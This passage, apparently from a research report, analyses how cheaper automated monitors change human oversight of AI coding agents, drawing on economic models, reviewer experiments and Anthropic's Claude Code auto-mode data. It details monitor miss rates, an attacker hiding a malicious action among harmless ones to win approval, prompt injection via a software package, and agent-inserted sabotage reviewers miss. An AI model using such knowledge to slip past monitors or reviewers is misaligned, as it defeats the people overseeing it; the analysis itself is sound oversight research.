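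Even without rivals, an organisation can fully offset the safety gain from a better monitor by taking more actions. Suppose it gains $1 from each action, and each action adds one in a million to the probability of a disaster that wipes out all the gains. If *N* is the number of actions and *h* the added risk from each, the expected gain is *N* × (1 − *hN*). This is largest at *N* = 1/(2*h*), or 500,000 actions, when the probability of disaster is 50%. A monitor that halves the risk of each action makes a million actions the best choice, and the probability of disaster is 50% again. If the organisation had work for only 500,000 actions, the monitor would cut that probability to 25%. The 50% figure depends on the simple payoff in this example, and an organisation that gained less from each extra action than from the one before would accept a lower risk.

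Compensation also depends on timing. *Notes on risk compensation* shows that if an AI lab fixes its capabilities and its own safety work before outsiders add more safety work, the lab can't compensate and its risk falls. Similarly, adding a monitor to an existing fleet of agents reduces harm at first, and compensation begins when the company next decides how many agents to run or what to let them do.

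Competition can make this worse. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a 2026 model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms race while facing a shared risk of disaster. The race can go on forever only if the risk is low, which suggests that making each step safer could keep the firms racing for longer.

In other models, safety can rise. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) finds that cheaper inputs such as computing power can make companies safer or less safe, depending on whether safety or performance scales faster with computing power. By the same logic, organisations have more reason to spend on oversight if monitors gain more from extra computing power than agents do. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* considers a single reasonable developer that benefits less and less from further capability. As its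 systems improve, the developer becomes willing to give up more usefulness for safety.

### When more escalations help less

Előd Takáts (2011), in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"*, models banks that must report suspicious payments to the government. The government uses the reports to choose what to investigate, and fines a bank that fails to report money laundering. A bank facing very high fines protects itself by reporting even slightly suspicious payments. At the extreme, it reports every payment, and investigators can no longer learn anything from the reports.

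Suppose that 10 of a bank's 10,000 payments involve laundering, that 8 of those are among the 100 it finds most suspicious, and that the government can investigate only 100 payments. If the bank reports only its 100 most suspicious payments, investigators find 8 cases. If it reports all 10,000 and investigators pick 100 at random, they find an average of 0.1 cases. Takáts considered American experience consistent with the theory, because reports increased as fines rose while prosecutions for money laundering fell, although other changes in enforcement could also explain the fall. Takáts proposed lower fines and a fee for each report as remedies.

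A team that is blamed for missed attacks, but never for false alarms, has the same reason to make its monitor escalate too much. The problem is worst when an escalation is only a yes or no. If the monitor can attach a reasonably accurate risk score to each flag, some of the information is preserved and reviewers can start with the worst cases.

In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) adds a reviewer who gets tired. The result comes from a simulation in which Turan assumed the fatigue curve and no person reviewed the actions.

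The simulation uses 125 coding-agent actions that Turan labelled by hand: 42 safe, 52 needing approval and 31 that should be blocked. A guard combining fixed rules and a language model gives each action a risk score and escalates those above a threshold to a simulated reviewer. The reviewer judges perfectly up to a set capacity, after which reliability falls by two percentage points with each further review until it reaches 20%. With a lower threshold, fewer dangerous actions bypass the reviewer, but more of them arrive after the reviewer has passed capacity and become less reliable.

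| Reviews before fatigue begins | Safest escalation rate | Dangerous actions missed at that rate | Dangerous actions missed if everything is escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

The safest escalation rates here are too high to guide ordinary work, because two thirds of the test actions were dangerous and many were chosen to be difficult. The more important result is that escalating everything was worse than escalating less, which follows from the assumption that the reviewer gets tired. If the reviewer had stayed perfect, escalating everything would have caught every dangerous action.

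Turan also simulates an attacker who hides one malicious action among harmless ones. If the guard escalates 88% of the harmless actions, 50 harmless actions are enough to get the malicious one approved 40% of the time. If it escalates 26%, the attack fails until the attacker has sent about 100 harmless actions. So an organisation that uses cheap machine checks to send more work to the same reviewers can catch a smaller share of malicious actions, even as coverage and the number of human decisions rise.

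### Telling the models apart

Most of these models predict some kind of thinning, but they differ on what thins. Ray's model predicts expansion, and several others allow it under particular conditions.

| Model | Prediction | When oversight could expand or hold up | Data that would test it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bastani and Cachon | Human effort falls as AI errors become rarer | The firm pays for finding planted errors, or a monitor concentrates real ones | Reviewers' catch rates at different error rates, with workload held constant |
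| Ray | Machine monitoring rises, in total and per agent, along with the number of agents | Already predicts expansion, provided noise grows faster than the team | Monitoring per agent as its price falls |
| Catalini and colleagues | People verify a shrinking share of what agents do | Tools cut the human time needed per check | Human minutes per check, and the share of agents' work that nobody checks |
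| Safety–performance trade-off | Extra performance or risk-taking uses up some of the safety gain | Demand is limited, or safety scales faster than performance | Agents' numbers, permissions and incidents before and after a monitor arrives |
| Takáts | Each escalation carries less information | False alarms also carry a cost, or scores show which flags matter | Share of escalations that turn out to be harmful as their number grows |
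| Turan | The catch rate falls once reviewers are overloaded | Reviewer capacity grows with escalations | Catch rate by position in the queue |

Some of these models predict the same observable behaviour for different reasons. If reviewers miss more planted errors after an organisation introduces a monitor, they may be tired, or they may have stopped looking because real errors have become rare. The organisation could distinguish these causes by independently varying the number of escalations and the share that contain errors. If fatigue is the cause, a shorter queue should help even when errors stay rare. A bonus for catching planted errors should help if the cause is weak incentives, even when the queue stays long.

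Ray's model and risk compensation both predict more agents after monitoring gets cheaper, so counting agents can't distinguish them either. A company could introduce the monitor to some teams before others and compare how many agents each team runs, what it lets them do, how much monitoring each agent gets and how many harmful actions get through. More monitoring per agent would fit Ray's model. If teams with the monitor also gave their agents riskier work, and harmful actions fell by less than the monitor's catch rate implied, that would be evidence of risk compensation.

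## Experiments on people who review machines' actions

The models show how cheaper monitoring could thin out human review, but not how much protection that review provided. If reviewers approve most harmful actions anyway, an organisation loses little protection by dropping the review. Experiments that plant harmful actions can directly measure how often reviewers approve them.

### What routine approval catches

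Anthropic ran the largest of these experiments, with 1,053 paid professional testers. The testers blocked the planted dangerous command 143 times (13.6%), and auto mode blocked it 937 times (89%). The opening example uses these catch rates.

The testers' refusals added almost nothing to the monitor's. The testers blocked only six of the 116 dangerous commands that the monitor missed, or about 5%. Together, the testers and the monitor would have stopped 943 of the dangerous commands, or 89.6%.

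The artificial setting could have biased the result in either direction. The testers had no code of their own at stake, but they knew someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful. Anthropic, which sells the product, also doesn't report how often the monitor blocked harmless commands in these sessions, and a monitor can reach a high catch rate by blocking too much.

Approval fatigue may not explain the whole fall in the testers' refusal rate, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic doesn't say whether the vendor randomised when the dangerous prompt appeared. If the vendor didn't, the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked quickly from the start. Fatigue is also only part of the problem, since testers approved about five in six dangerous commands even early in a session.

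Anthropic found a similar gap in real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. A model graded the harm. Users had chosen their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

The day after Anthropic published the results, the programmer Simon Willison accepted on his blog that asking people to click "OK" every few steps won't keep an agent safe. But he pointed out that the monitor still missed 11% of the commands, and he wanted more independent evidence that it stops prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads. In his example, a software package tells the agent to download some files before running its tests. The command looks routine, but the download contains malicious code. He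 prefers to keep agents away from data and tools that could do harm.

Surveys suggest that careless approval is common outside the laboratory too. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% still often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only 3 of 16 agent users said they read permission prompts carefully, and 13 said they clicked "Always Allow" just to dismiss them. Both findings are self-reported and measure attention rather than harm. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) comes closer to measuring harm. It examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, the actions had been approved automatically.

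### Better information and more time

People may approve dangerous actions because permission prompts contain so little information. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who allows an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file, then asks to send the file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is unremarkable, so the reviewer can see the problem only by connecting the request to the earlier copying.

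They gave 80 unpaid volunteers one of four approval screens and asked each person to decide on 12 requests, half of them unsafe.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The action's exact details as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The user's restrictions and a log of earlier steps as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
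| The same facts, organised around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Human reviewers can catch far more than Anthropic's testers did. With the best screen, volunteers stopped three quarters of the unsafe requests. Compared with the shortest prompt, though, they took twice as long and refused more legitimate requests. Most of the improvement came from adding information. The further gain from organising it was about 8 percentage points after adjustment, with a 95% interval from a 20-point improvement to a 4-point decline.

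A clearer display can also make people more confident without making them more accurate. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) ran three studies, each with 12 technology company employees who checked the work of Magentic-UI, an agent that uses a web browser.

In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once with the agent's standard display, which lists every step. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 completed attempts were wrong. In six, the agent couldn't find a child's ticket price, so it estimated one. Three participants noticed, but none of them got the right answer.

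The second study compared three ways to summarise the agent's work. Participants recognised 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a short text linked to screenshots, and 65% with a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants also took longest with the checklist, and each format was used for different tasks, so the comparison is rough. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable.

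For the third study, the researchers built the checklist into a new interface and tested it against the standard display with 12 new participants. Average time per answer fell slightly, from 233 to 221 seconds. When participants correctly identified a wrong answer, they took 230 seconds instead of 271. Accuracy rose from 73% to 77%, but this was only two more correct judgments out of 48, which isn't a meaningful gain. The detailed results imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each interface, and that the two extra correct judgments came from rejecting fewer good answers. When participants accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence rose from 3.6 to 4.8 on a seven-point scale.

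This interface made each check faster but did not change the catch rate. A manager who judged it by speed and reviewers' confidence might wrongly conclude that reviewers could safely handle more agents.

Confidence was an equally poor guide in Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), *Looks Fine to Me*. They asked 36 people to complete short Python tasks with a coding agent that sometimes introduced a fault the supplied tests didn't detect. Participants fixed 28 of the 71 faults. In 34 of the 43 failures, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

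Participants did some checking beyond the required tests in 65 of the 71 tasks, but the checks they chose produced evidence of the fault in only 35. One fault, for example, made a billing function ignore refunds. Entering a charge and an equal refund would reveal it, but running the supplied example again would not. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they found the fault and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. They probably spent some of the extra time on repairs, so the difference doesn't show that five more minutes would have been enough to find the missed faults.

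### When harmful actions are rare

Half of the requests in Hossain and colleagues' study were unsafe. Real agents seldom ask to do something harmful, and people are worse at finding things that rarely appear. In 2005 the psychologists Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked people to look for tools in cluttered images that resembled baggage X-rays. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when 1% did.

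*Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) found the same pattern among people who label data for AI systems. As targets became more common, they missed a smaller share of them and raised more false alarms. Combining several people's judgments usually reduced both kinds of error, but not where targets made up 10% of the items and individuals missed more than half of them. In that case, a majority vote increases misses. If three independent reviewers each miss 60% of harmful actions, their majority misses about 65%. An organisation that responds to rare harm by adding a second and third approver could therefore increase total human attention and catch a smaller share of harmful actions.

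When unsafe requests are rare, reviewers also catch fewer of them per minute of review, even if they stay alert. The following estimates use the shortest prompt in Hossain and colleagues' study and treat its median time as an average. When half of the requests are unsafe, reviewers stop one about every 72 seconds. If one request in a thousand were unsafe and reviewers were just as good at recognising it, each catch would take about ten hours of review, during which they would also refuse some 185 legitimate requests. At the 13.6% catch rate of Anthropic's testers, each catch would take about 33 hours.

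If a monitor as good as Anthropic's had already blocked what it could, and people approved the rest in the same way, they would catch about 5% of the harmful actions it missed. Each catch would take roughly 800 hours, or about $48,000 at $60 an hour. This estimate combines two very different experiments, so only its order of magnitude means much. But it suggests that an organisation with a good monitor loses little by dropping routine approval of every action, unless a single harmful action could cost it tens of thousands of dollars. Reviewers would probably prevent more harm by spending the same hours on slower, better-informed reviews of a few actions.

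People can also regain some alertness. Wolfe and colleagues later found that short bursts of practice with frequent targets and feedback reduced misses when targets became rare again. Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants their results after three tasks, and the share of hidden faults they fixed rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second. Practice may explain part of that rise. Both findings support planting known errors in a reviewer's queue, which Yin and colleagues proposed as a way to pay reviewers for looking.

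### People who review only what a machine flags

A monitor that escalates suspicious actions should help with both problems, because reviewers see fewer requests and a larger share of them are harmful. The experimental evidence for this is mixed.

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an AI assistant through a simulated day. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user asked for, such as reading bank transactions or buying an airport lounge pass. One group reviewed every action. A second group reviewed only the ten actions that a model had escalated, which included all seven that overstepped. The model had already allowed the other eight, which were harmless.

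The group that saw everything blocked 59.6% of the overreach, and the group with the filter blocked 53.9%. The difference could easily be chance. There is no sign that the filter made people better at recognising overreach, even though it cut the number of prompts by 44% and the average time they spent on each rose from about 8 seconds to 12.

A third group wrote standing rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They mostly chose "ask me", then approved two thirds of the overreach they were asked about. They blocked only about 40% of the overreach overall. These figures probably understate people's judgment, since a user might welcome some of the extra actions. For instance, most people in every group let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight.

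People also override accurate warnings. *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment with more than 100 developers, 94% of whom failed to notice sabotage that a coding agent had inserted. When a monitor explicitly warned them, 56% still accepted the malicious code. A warning evidently helps a great deal, but it is much weaker than blocking the code.

In the opening example, the software team's staff refused every harmful command that the monitor flagged. If they refused only 44%, the overall catch rate would fall from 89% to about 39%, and misses would rise from 6.6 a day to about 37, even if coverage and human attention per action stayed the same.

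### Supervising several agents at once

Anyone who runs many agents must also divide their attention between them. In 2010, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed decades of experiments on this, most of which used tasks modelled on aviation and process control. They concluded that complacency, the tendency to stop checking automation that usually works, appears mainly when other tasks compete for the operator's attention. It affects experts as well as novices, and simple practice doesn't remove it.

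Dissanayake and colleagues found hints of complacency even in people who worked on one task at a time. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden faults that came directly after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. This would mean that a single success was enough to undo the warning effect of a failure, but the second figure comes from only six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain.

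Research on robots offers a way to calculate how many machines one person can supervise. In 2003 Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich called this number fan-out:

fan-out = (time a robot can work unattended + time the operator then spends on it) ÷ time the operator spends on it.

Suppose a coding agent works for 8 minutes and then needs 2 minutes of attention. One person can supervise (8 + 2) ÷ 2 = 5 agents. If an automated monitor takes over the routine approvals, so that each agent works for 38 minutes between interruptions, one person can supervise 20. The person is fully occupied in both cases, but each agent now gets 3 minutes of attention an hour instead of 12.

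This is an upper limit, since it assumes that agents never need help at the same moment. Mary Cummings and colleagues later added the time that robots spend waiting for a busy operator. If each agent also waits 2 minutes for every 2 minutes of attention, fan-out drops from 20 to about 10. Olsen and Goodrich defined the unattended time as how long a robot can work before its performance becomes unacceptable. Nobody knows when a coding agent with a hidden fault reaches that point. If a supervisor instead counts the time until the agent next asks for help, an agent that never asks will seem to need no supervision.

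Long and colleagues tested something close to this with 16 developers at a technology company. Each developer had 20 minutes to complete six coding tasks with as many agents as they liked, once using ordinary tools and once using a new system that planned the work and showed which agents needed attention. With the new system, the average peak number of agents rose from 2.31 to 3.25, and developers completed 63% more tasks per minute. They reported much less effort in tracking agents and noticed more often when one had finished or was stuck. Their ratings of how much control they had and how well their interventions redirected the agents didn't change significantly.

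When supervision became easier, people ran about 40% more agents but didn't feel any more in control of them. The study can't show whether more faults got through, because the task excluded code review. Having only six tasks probably also limited the increase in agents, since 14 of the 16 developers finished all six with the new system.

This is the only one of these experiments in which participants chose how many agents to run, but its 20-minute sessions can't show how many a firm would deploy.

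## Usage records from software development with AI agents

In the experiments, researchers usually decided how many actions people would review, but at work people decide for themselves how many agents to run, what to check and when to stop checking. Software development has unusually full records of these choices, because coding agents log their sessions and programmers keep a history of every change to the code. Much of the detailed data comes from Anthropic, which has published figures on its own product and staff.

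### What the monitor in Claude Code checks

Anthropic launched auto mode in March 2026 as an alternative to approving Claude Code's actions by hand. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, each action takes one of three routes:

- Tools that can't change anything, such as those that read or search files, run without further checks. So do actions that match a narrow rule the user has written, such as permission to run a code formatter.
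- Edits to files inside the project also run without further checks.
- Everything else, including shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project, goes to a classifier, an AI model that allows or blocks it.

Most actions take one of the first two routes, where fixed rules approve them by type and nothing examines their content first. The classifier doesn't read the code an agent writes into the project unless the agent then runs it. Anthropic reasons that people can review those edits later in the version history. So auto mode takes over approving commands but still relies on people to review code.

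The classifier works in two stages. A fast filter, which leans towards blocking, answers yes or no. If the filter flags the action, the model reasons about it at greater length and makes the final decision. It receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't talk it into approving something. Anthropic tested the fast filter alone and then the two stages together:

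| Test | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real actions by employees' agents) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Harmful actions missed (52 real cases) | 6.6% | 17% |
| Attempts to leak data missed (1,000 invented cases) | 1.8% | 5.7% |

Adding the second stage removed most of the false alarms but more than doubled the share of harmful actions missed. If the classifier judged all 60,000 daily actions of the two-hundred-agent team in the opening example at these rates, the fast filter alone would block about 5,100 harmless actions a day and miss 4 of the 60 harmful ones. The two stages together would block 240 harmless actions and miss 10 harmful ones. Reviewing the fast filter's false alarms at a minute each would take the staff 85 hours a day, and they have ten. Anthropic accepted more missed harmful actions to save human attention. But with only 52 real cases,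 the true miss rate for the two stages could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%.

A blocked action goes back to the agent, which usually looks for a safer way to continue or asks the user. Only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session does Claude Code return to manual approval, or stop if no user is present. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, an agent doing only harmless work would take about 5,000 actions to reach twenty blocks. Real blocks probably come in clusters, because an agent may try several versions of the same forbidden step. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at the software company Gusto included at least one block. The rate of escalation to people must therefore be much lower than the 1% in the opening example, at least for agents doing ordinary work.

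How much a monitor adds also depends on the agent. Trajectory Labs tested coding agents with malicious instructions hidden in the material they read. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol carried out 19% of the attacks when it had full access and no monitor, and 5.8% with the automated review in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, so the monitor stopped about 70% of the attacks that would have succeeded. Anthropic's latest models carried out an average of 0.09% with no monitor and none with auto mode, so there were almost no attacks for the monitor to stop. Anthropic commissioned this comparison with a competitor, and OpenAI had released a new version of its review system by the time the results came out.

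### What auto mode replaced

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. Companies on the Enterprise plan could still choose their default, though Anthropic planned to switch them too. In late October, it announced the same default for most of its other Claude apps.

A week before the August change, Anthropic stopped charging subscribers for the computing that the classifier uses, which made machine checks free for them. This price cut came too close to the new default for anyone to separate the two effects, though it would otherwise have been a good opportunity to measure rebound. Later growth in agents' actions could come from the free checks, the missing prompts or better models.

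Whether auto mode increased or reduced oversight depends on what each user did before. Users approved 97% of permission prompts, and many had arranged to see fewer of them. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that approved some shell commands in advance, and the share was growing by about one percentage point a week. Many of these rules allowed any Python or Node program, which in practice allows almost anything. About 62% of users had switched off the prompts at some point or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands.

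A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts bypassed, so the fair comparison for them is with no check at all. Human attention to each command in these sessions was already close to zero, so auto mode could hardly reduce it, while machine coverage increased. Auto mode also sets aside the broadest rules users had set, so commands that used to run automatically now go to the classifier.

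*How we built Claude Code auto mode* concedes that the classifier is arguably a step backwards for someone who reads every prompt, and Anthropic still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to live systems. Such careful reviewers seem to be rare. Three quarters of sessions began with checks turned on. If people in those sessions refused dangerous commands as often as the 1,053 paid testers did, and dangerous commands were equally common in all sessions, the average catch rate would have been only about 10%. But Anthropic hasn't published how many auto mode users came from each group, so it isn't possible to say how much human attention the new mode removed.

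Users look harder at some requests than others. When Claude Code presents a plan for approval, they reject it 39% of the time, compared with 3% for single commands. Some of those rejections are probably changes of mind about the design, unrelated to safety. Still, the gap suggests that people focus their attention where they have something to contribute. A team that stopped approving commands and read plans more carefully could give each action less human attention on average and still have better oversight.

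Among business customers, auto mode users produced 25% more pull requests. If they had put all the attention they saved into closer checking, output should have stayed about the same, so the increase looks like rebound. But keener developers may have switched first, and Anthropic doesn't describe the comparison group, which could include people who approved every command and people who approved none. Pull requests also vary in size, and a developer whose agent works overnight may split the results into more of them. Better evidence would come from switching auto mode on for randomly chosen teams and following the same developers before and after.

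Even if auto mode caused the whole increase, total time spent approving commands almost certainly fell, because a 25% rise in output is small compared with the removal of nearly all the prompts. The extra load falls on the people who review finished changes. If their hours stay fixed, 25% more pull requests leaves them 20% less time for each. Anthropic describes two customers where agents already hand people finished pull requests. At Adobe, agents build and check web pages, and engineers receive the pull requests. At the self-driving company Nuro, agents run experiments overnight and return pull requests for people to review in the morning.

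### How supervision changes with experience

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used logs from late 2025 and early 2026, before auto mode existed, to study how people supervise Claude Code as they get used to it. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval about 20% of the time, while those who had reached 750 sessions did so more than 40% of the time.

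Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with about 5% for new users. A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

Anthropic interprets the two trends as a change in how users supervise agents as they gain experience. Beginners approve each action in advance, so they have little reason to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent work, watch it, and step in when something goes wrong. On this interpretation, users have replaced many shallow checks with fewer, better-chosen ones. Anthropic concludes that oversight requires being able to intervene when it matters, not approving every action.

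Experienced users may instead supervise less and interrupt for other reasons. Anthropic mentions that they may take on harder tasks, which need more human input, and that the product's defaults push beginners towards approving each action. The common reasons it lists for interrupting also weaken the link with oversight. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections. In 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Another 7% came from users who had already got enough help, 7% from users who wanted to do the next step themselves, and 5% from users who had changed their requirements. Only the first group, and perhaps part of the second, closely resembles catching a mistake.

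Anthropic counts interruptions per turn, and one turn can contain many actions. Experienced users interrupt more often per turn than beginners, but they would interrupt less often per action if their turns contained more than 1.8 times as many actions. The median turn stayed at around 45 seconds, which gives no sign that typical turns came to contain more actions. But the longest 0.1% of turns went from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January, and a single interruption in one of those covers far more work than one in a typical turn.

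Experienced users may also have differed from other users from the start. The analysis included only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions before Anthropic published in February had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users might have chosen automatic approval even in their first week. Following the same people over time would show how much of the change comes from experience.

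Among Anthropic's own staff, one of these measures moved in the opposite direction. The average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. Anthropic presents this as people getting better results with less intervention, although it treats more interruptions as a good sign among customers. Both interpretations could be right, since a more reliable agent needs less correcting, but we can't tell from intervention counts alone whether oversight is improving. We would also need to know how many mistakes the agent made and how many of them people caught.

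Anthropic also examined nearly a million individual actions by agents that customers had built on its models. Claude classified the actions and found some human involvement in 73% of them. The share was 87% for the simplest tasks and 67% for the most complex, so people were less often involved where mistakes are probably hardest to spot. Anthropic suggests that complex tasks have too many steps to approve one by one, and that experienced users may do more of the complex tasks. Its manual checks found that Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, so the real shares are probably lower. But some customers may review the work later, outside the records Anthropic can see. About 0.8% of the actions appeared to be irreversible.

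Agents also influence which work people look at. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. These questions can direct people's attention to the right places if the agent detects its own uncertainty, but they won't help with mistakes it fails to detect.

### Six agent hours for each human hour

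*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) shows how far agent use can grow when a company has few limits on it. The study found that by August 2026, AI agents worked six hours for every hour worked by employees. In the research organisation, the ratio was 19 to 1, according to *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (Park, 2026), a detailed Korean summary of the study.

The 6 to 1 ratio counts only sessions that employees started and took part in, so including agents that run on their own schedule would raise it. When an agent hands parts of a job to several others, the study adds up the hours of all of them. It leaves out waits of more than 30 minutes and assumes that each employee works 40 hours a week. Because an agent takes many more actions in an hour than a person does, the ratio gives some indication of how much work there is to oversee, but not of how many actions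 that work contains.

Reading time gives a better idea of the limits on human review. The study estimated how long an employee would need to read a week's output from their own agents, assuming 0.75 words per token and 250 words a minute. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, gives the results by department:

| Department | Hours to read one week's output | Share readable in a 40-hour week |
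|---|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 | 100% |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 | 100% |
| Finance and accounting | 43 | 93% |
| Engineering and research | 424 | 9% |

An engineer who read for all 168 hours of the week would still fall far behind, and one who set aside an eight-hour day each week would get through about 2%. These estimates are generous because they assume 250 words a minute, which is a speed for ordinary prose, and people read code more slowly when looking for faults.

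By this estimate, engineers cannot realistically read everything their agents write. They can only read a sample, or what something else has selected for them. Marketers could still read all of their agents' output in about a third of their working week. Nobody needs to read everything, because much of the output is probably intermediate work, and a programmer can test a function without reading how the agent arrived at it.

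Employees have been doing more "meta-work", which includes writing instructions for agents, reviewing their plans, building dashboards and monitoring them. Quiroz-Gutierrez's *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (2026) reports that meta-work rose from 10% to 22% of employees' interactive sessions. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026), drawing on the Guardian, describes the 22% as a share of employees' time, which is a different quantity. According to Park, the figure comes from an automated classifier applied to 2,000 one-line summaries of chats. A two-minute chat would count as much as a two-hour one.

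Meta-work also includes more than oversight. Writing better instructions may prevent mistakes, but it isn't checking for them. Some meta-work automates the checking, as when employees have one agent review another's output or sort its requests for attention. The rise from 10% to 22% is still evidence that people put some of the time they saved into managing agents. If the hours spent on meta-work also doubled, they would have grown far more slowly than the agents' output probably did, which would fit the pattern of rising total oversight and falling attention per action.

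### Waiting for a person

Agents in Claude sessions spent about 80% of the elapsed time waiting for human input. One employee described managing "an army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention." Another, an engineer Hochstein quotes, complained that agents give trivial requests the same urgency as serious ones.

This waiting leaves room for rebound. In an average hour, an agent works for 12 minutes and waits for 48. If better tools halved the waiting, the same 12 minutes of work would take 36 minutes, and the agent could do two thirds more in a day. The human input would then be spread over more work. Hochstein notes that the study doesn't discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. An idle agent costs little, and the wait may be useful if someone is thinking about what the agent should do next.

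By August, auto mode was the default for all Claude Code work inside Anthropic, so permission prompts probably don't account for much of the remaining delay. Agents were probably waiting for decisions, answers and new instructions, which an automated monitor doesn't supply. This limits how much growth automated approval can cause on its own. It also suggests that once machines do the routine checks, the scarcest human contribution is deciding what the agents should do.

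### More code, similar revert rates

If the people at Anthropic were overwhelmed, we would expect worse code to get through. To check for this, the workforce study compared code that agents wrote with code that people wrote themselves, matching the two by person, month and part of the codebase. Park reports that the share of code deleted within 90 days and the share explicitly reverted did not differ between agents' code and people's code.

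This result is some of the best evidence against the idea that quality must collapse as volume grows. The comparison holds fixed a person's habits and the difficulty of a particular part of the codebase, so neither can explain the result. But people choose which tasks to delegate, and if they gave agents the easier ones, equal revert rates would mean that the agents did worse on comparable work.

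A revert also requires someone to notice the problem. Code that nobody reads closely and that causes no visible failure within 90 days is counted the same as code with no faults. Thinner human review could therefore lower the revert rate while leaving more faults in place. The measure works best for faults that break something quickly and worst for subtle ones, such as a security hole that no one has yet exploited.

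Even at the same miss rate, reviewers also miss more faults when engineers make more commits, or saved sets of code changes. Engineers at Anthropic made 5.1 times as many commits per person as in December 2025. To keep the number of missed faults level, either the share of commits with faults or the share of faults that reviewers miss would have to fall by about 80%.

To find out whether agents caused the extra output, the researchers compared 192 engineers who adopted them with 74 who had not. They counted engineers as adopters from their first month with at least five agent sessions, and controlled for lasting differences between engineers and for changes that affected everyone in a given month. The adopters added much more code after they started using agents. The researchers acknowledge that adoption wasn't random, so an engineer may have turned to agents just when a large project began.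 Another limitation is that the comparison measures the effect of agents, not of cheaper oversight. Better models, new tools and pressure to use them could have raised output with no change in the cost of checking.

Anthropic is unusual in other ways too. It tripled in size within a year and sells the agents it was studying. It also released only summary figures, so outsiders can't reproduce the results. According to Bot Mutiny, outside researchers quoted by the Guardian questioned the motives behind the report and its framing, and the newspaper noted that Anthropic could list on the stock market as soon as November. The study has detailed records that no outsider could collect, and some of its results, such as the 424 hours of reading, are unflattering for a company that wants people to oversee AI. But it shows only what can happen at a firm that has gone unusually far with agents, so its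 results may not hold at a typical one.

### Whether code review keeps pace

In code review, a second person traditionally looks at a change before it becomes part of the product. Auto mode relies on this review for edits inside a project, and there is now much more code to review. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that, as of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged, up from a few percent before Claude Code launched in February 2025. The amount of code merged per engineer stayed constant from 2021 to 2024, then rose in 2025 and more steeply in 2026.

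Kwa (2026), a researcher at the AI evaluation organisation METR, cites an eightfold rise by the second quarter of 2026. He uses this figure to estimate that coding agents alone had more than doubled the effective output of Anthropic's researchers, assuming a line of code was worth as much as before. He notes that some colleagues disagree with the assumptions and the conclusion.

With the same eightfold increase in lines of code, an engineer who used to spend five hours a week reviewing colleagues' code would now need 40 hours to spend as much time on each line. If the engineer still spends five hours, review time per line has fallen by 87.5%. Agents may write wordier code, which would make the loss less serious, and an automated reviewer can still cover every line.

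The change extends beyond one company. In another study, of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, Anthropic reports that the share of GitHub projects with activity by coding agents has more than doubled since late 2025.

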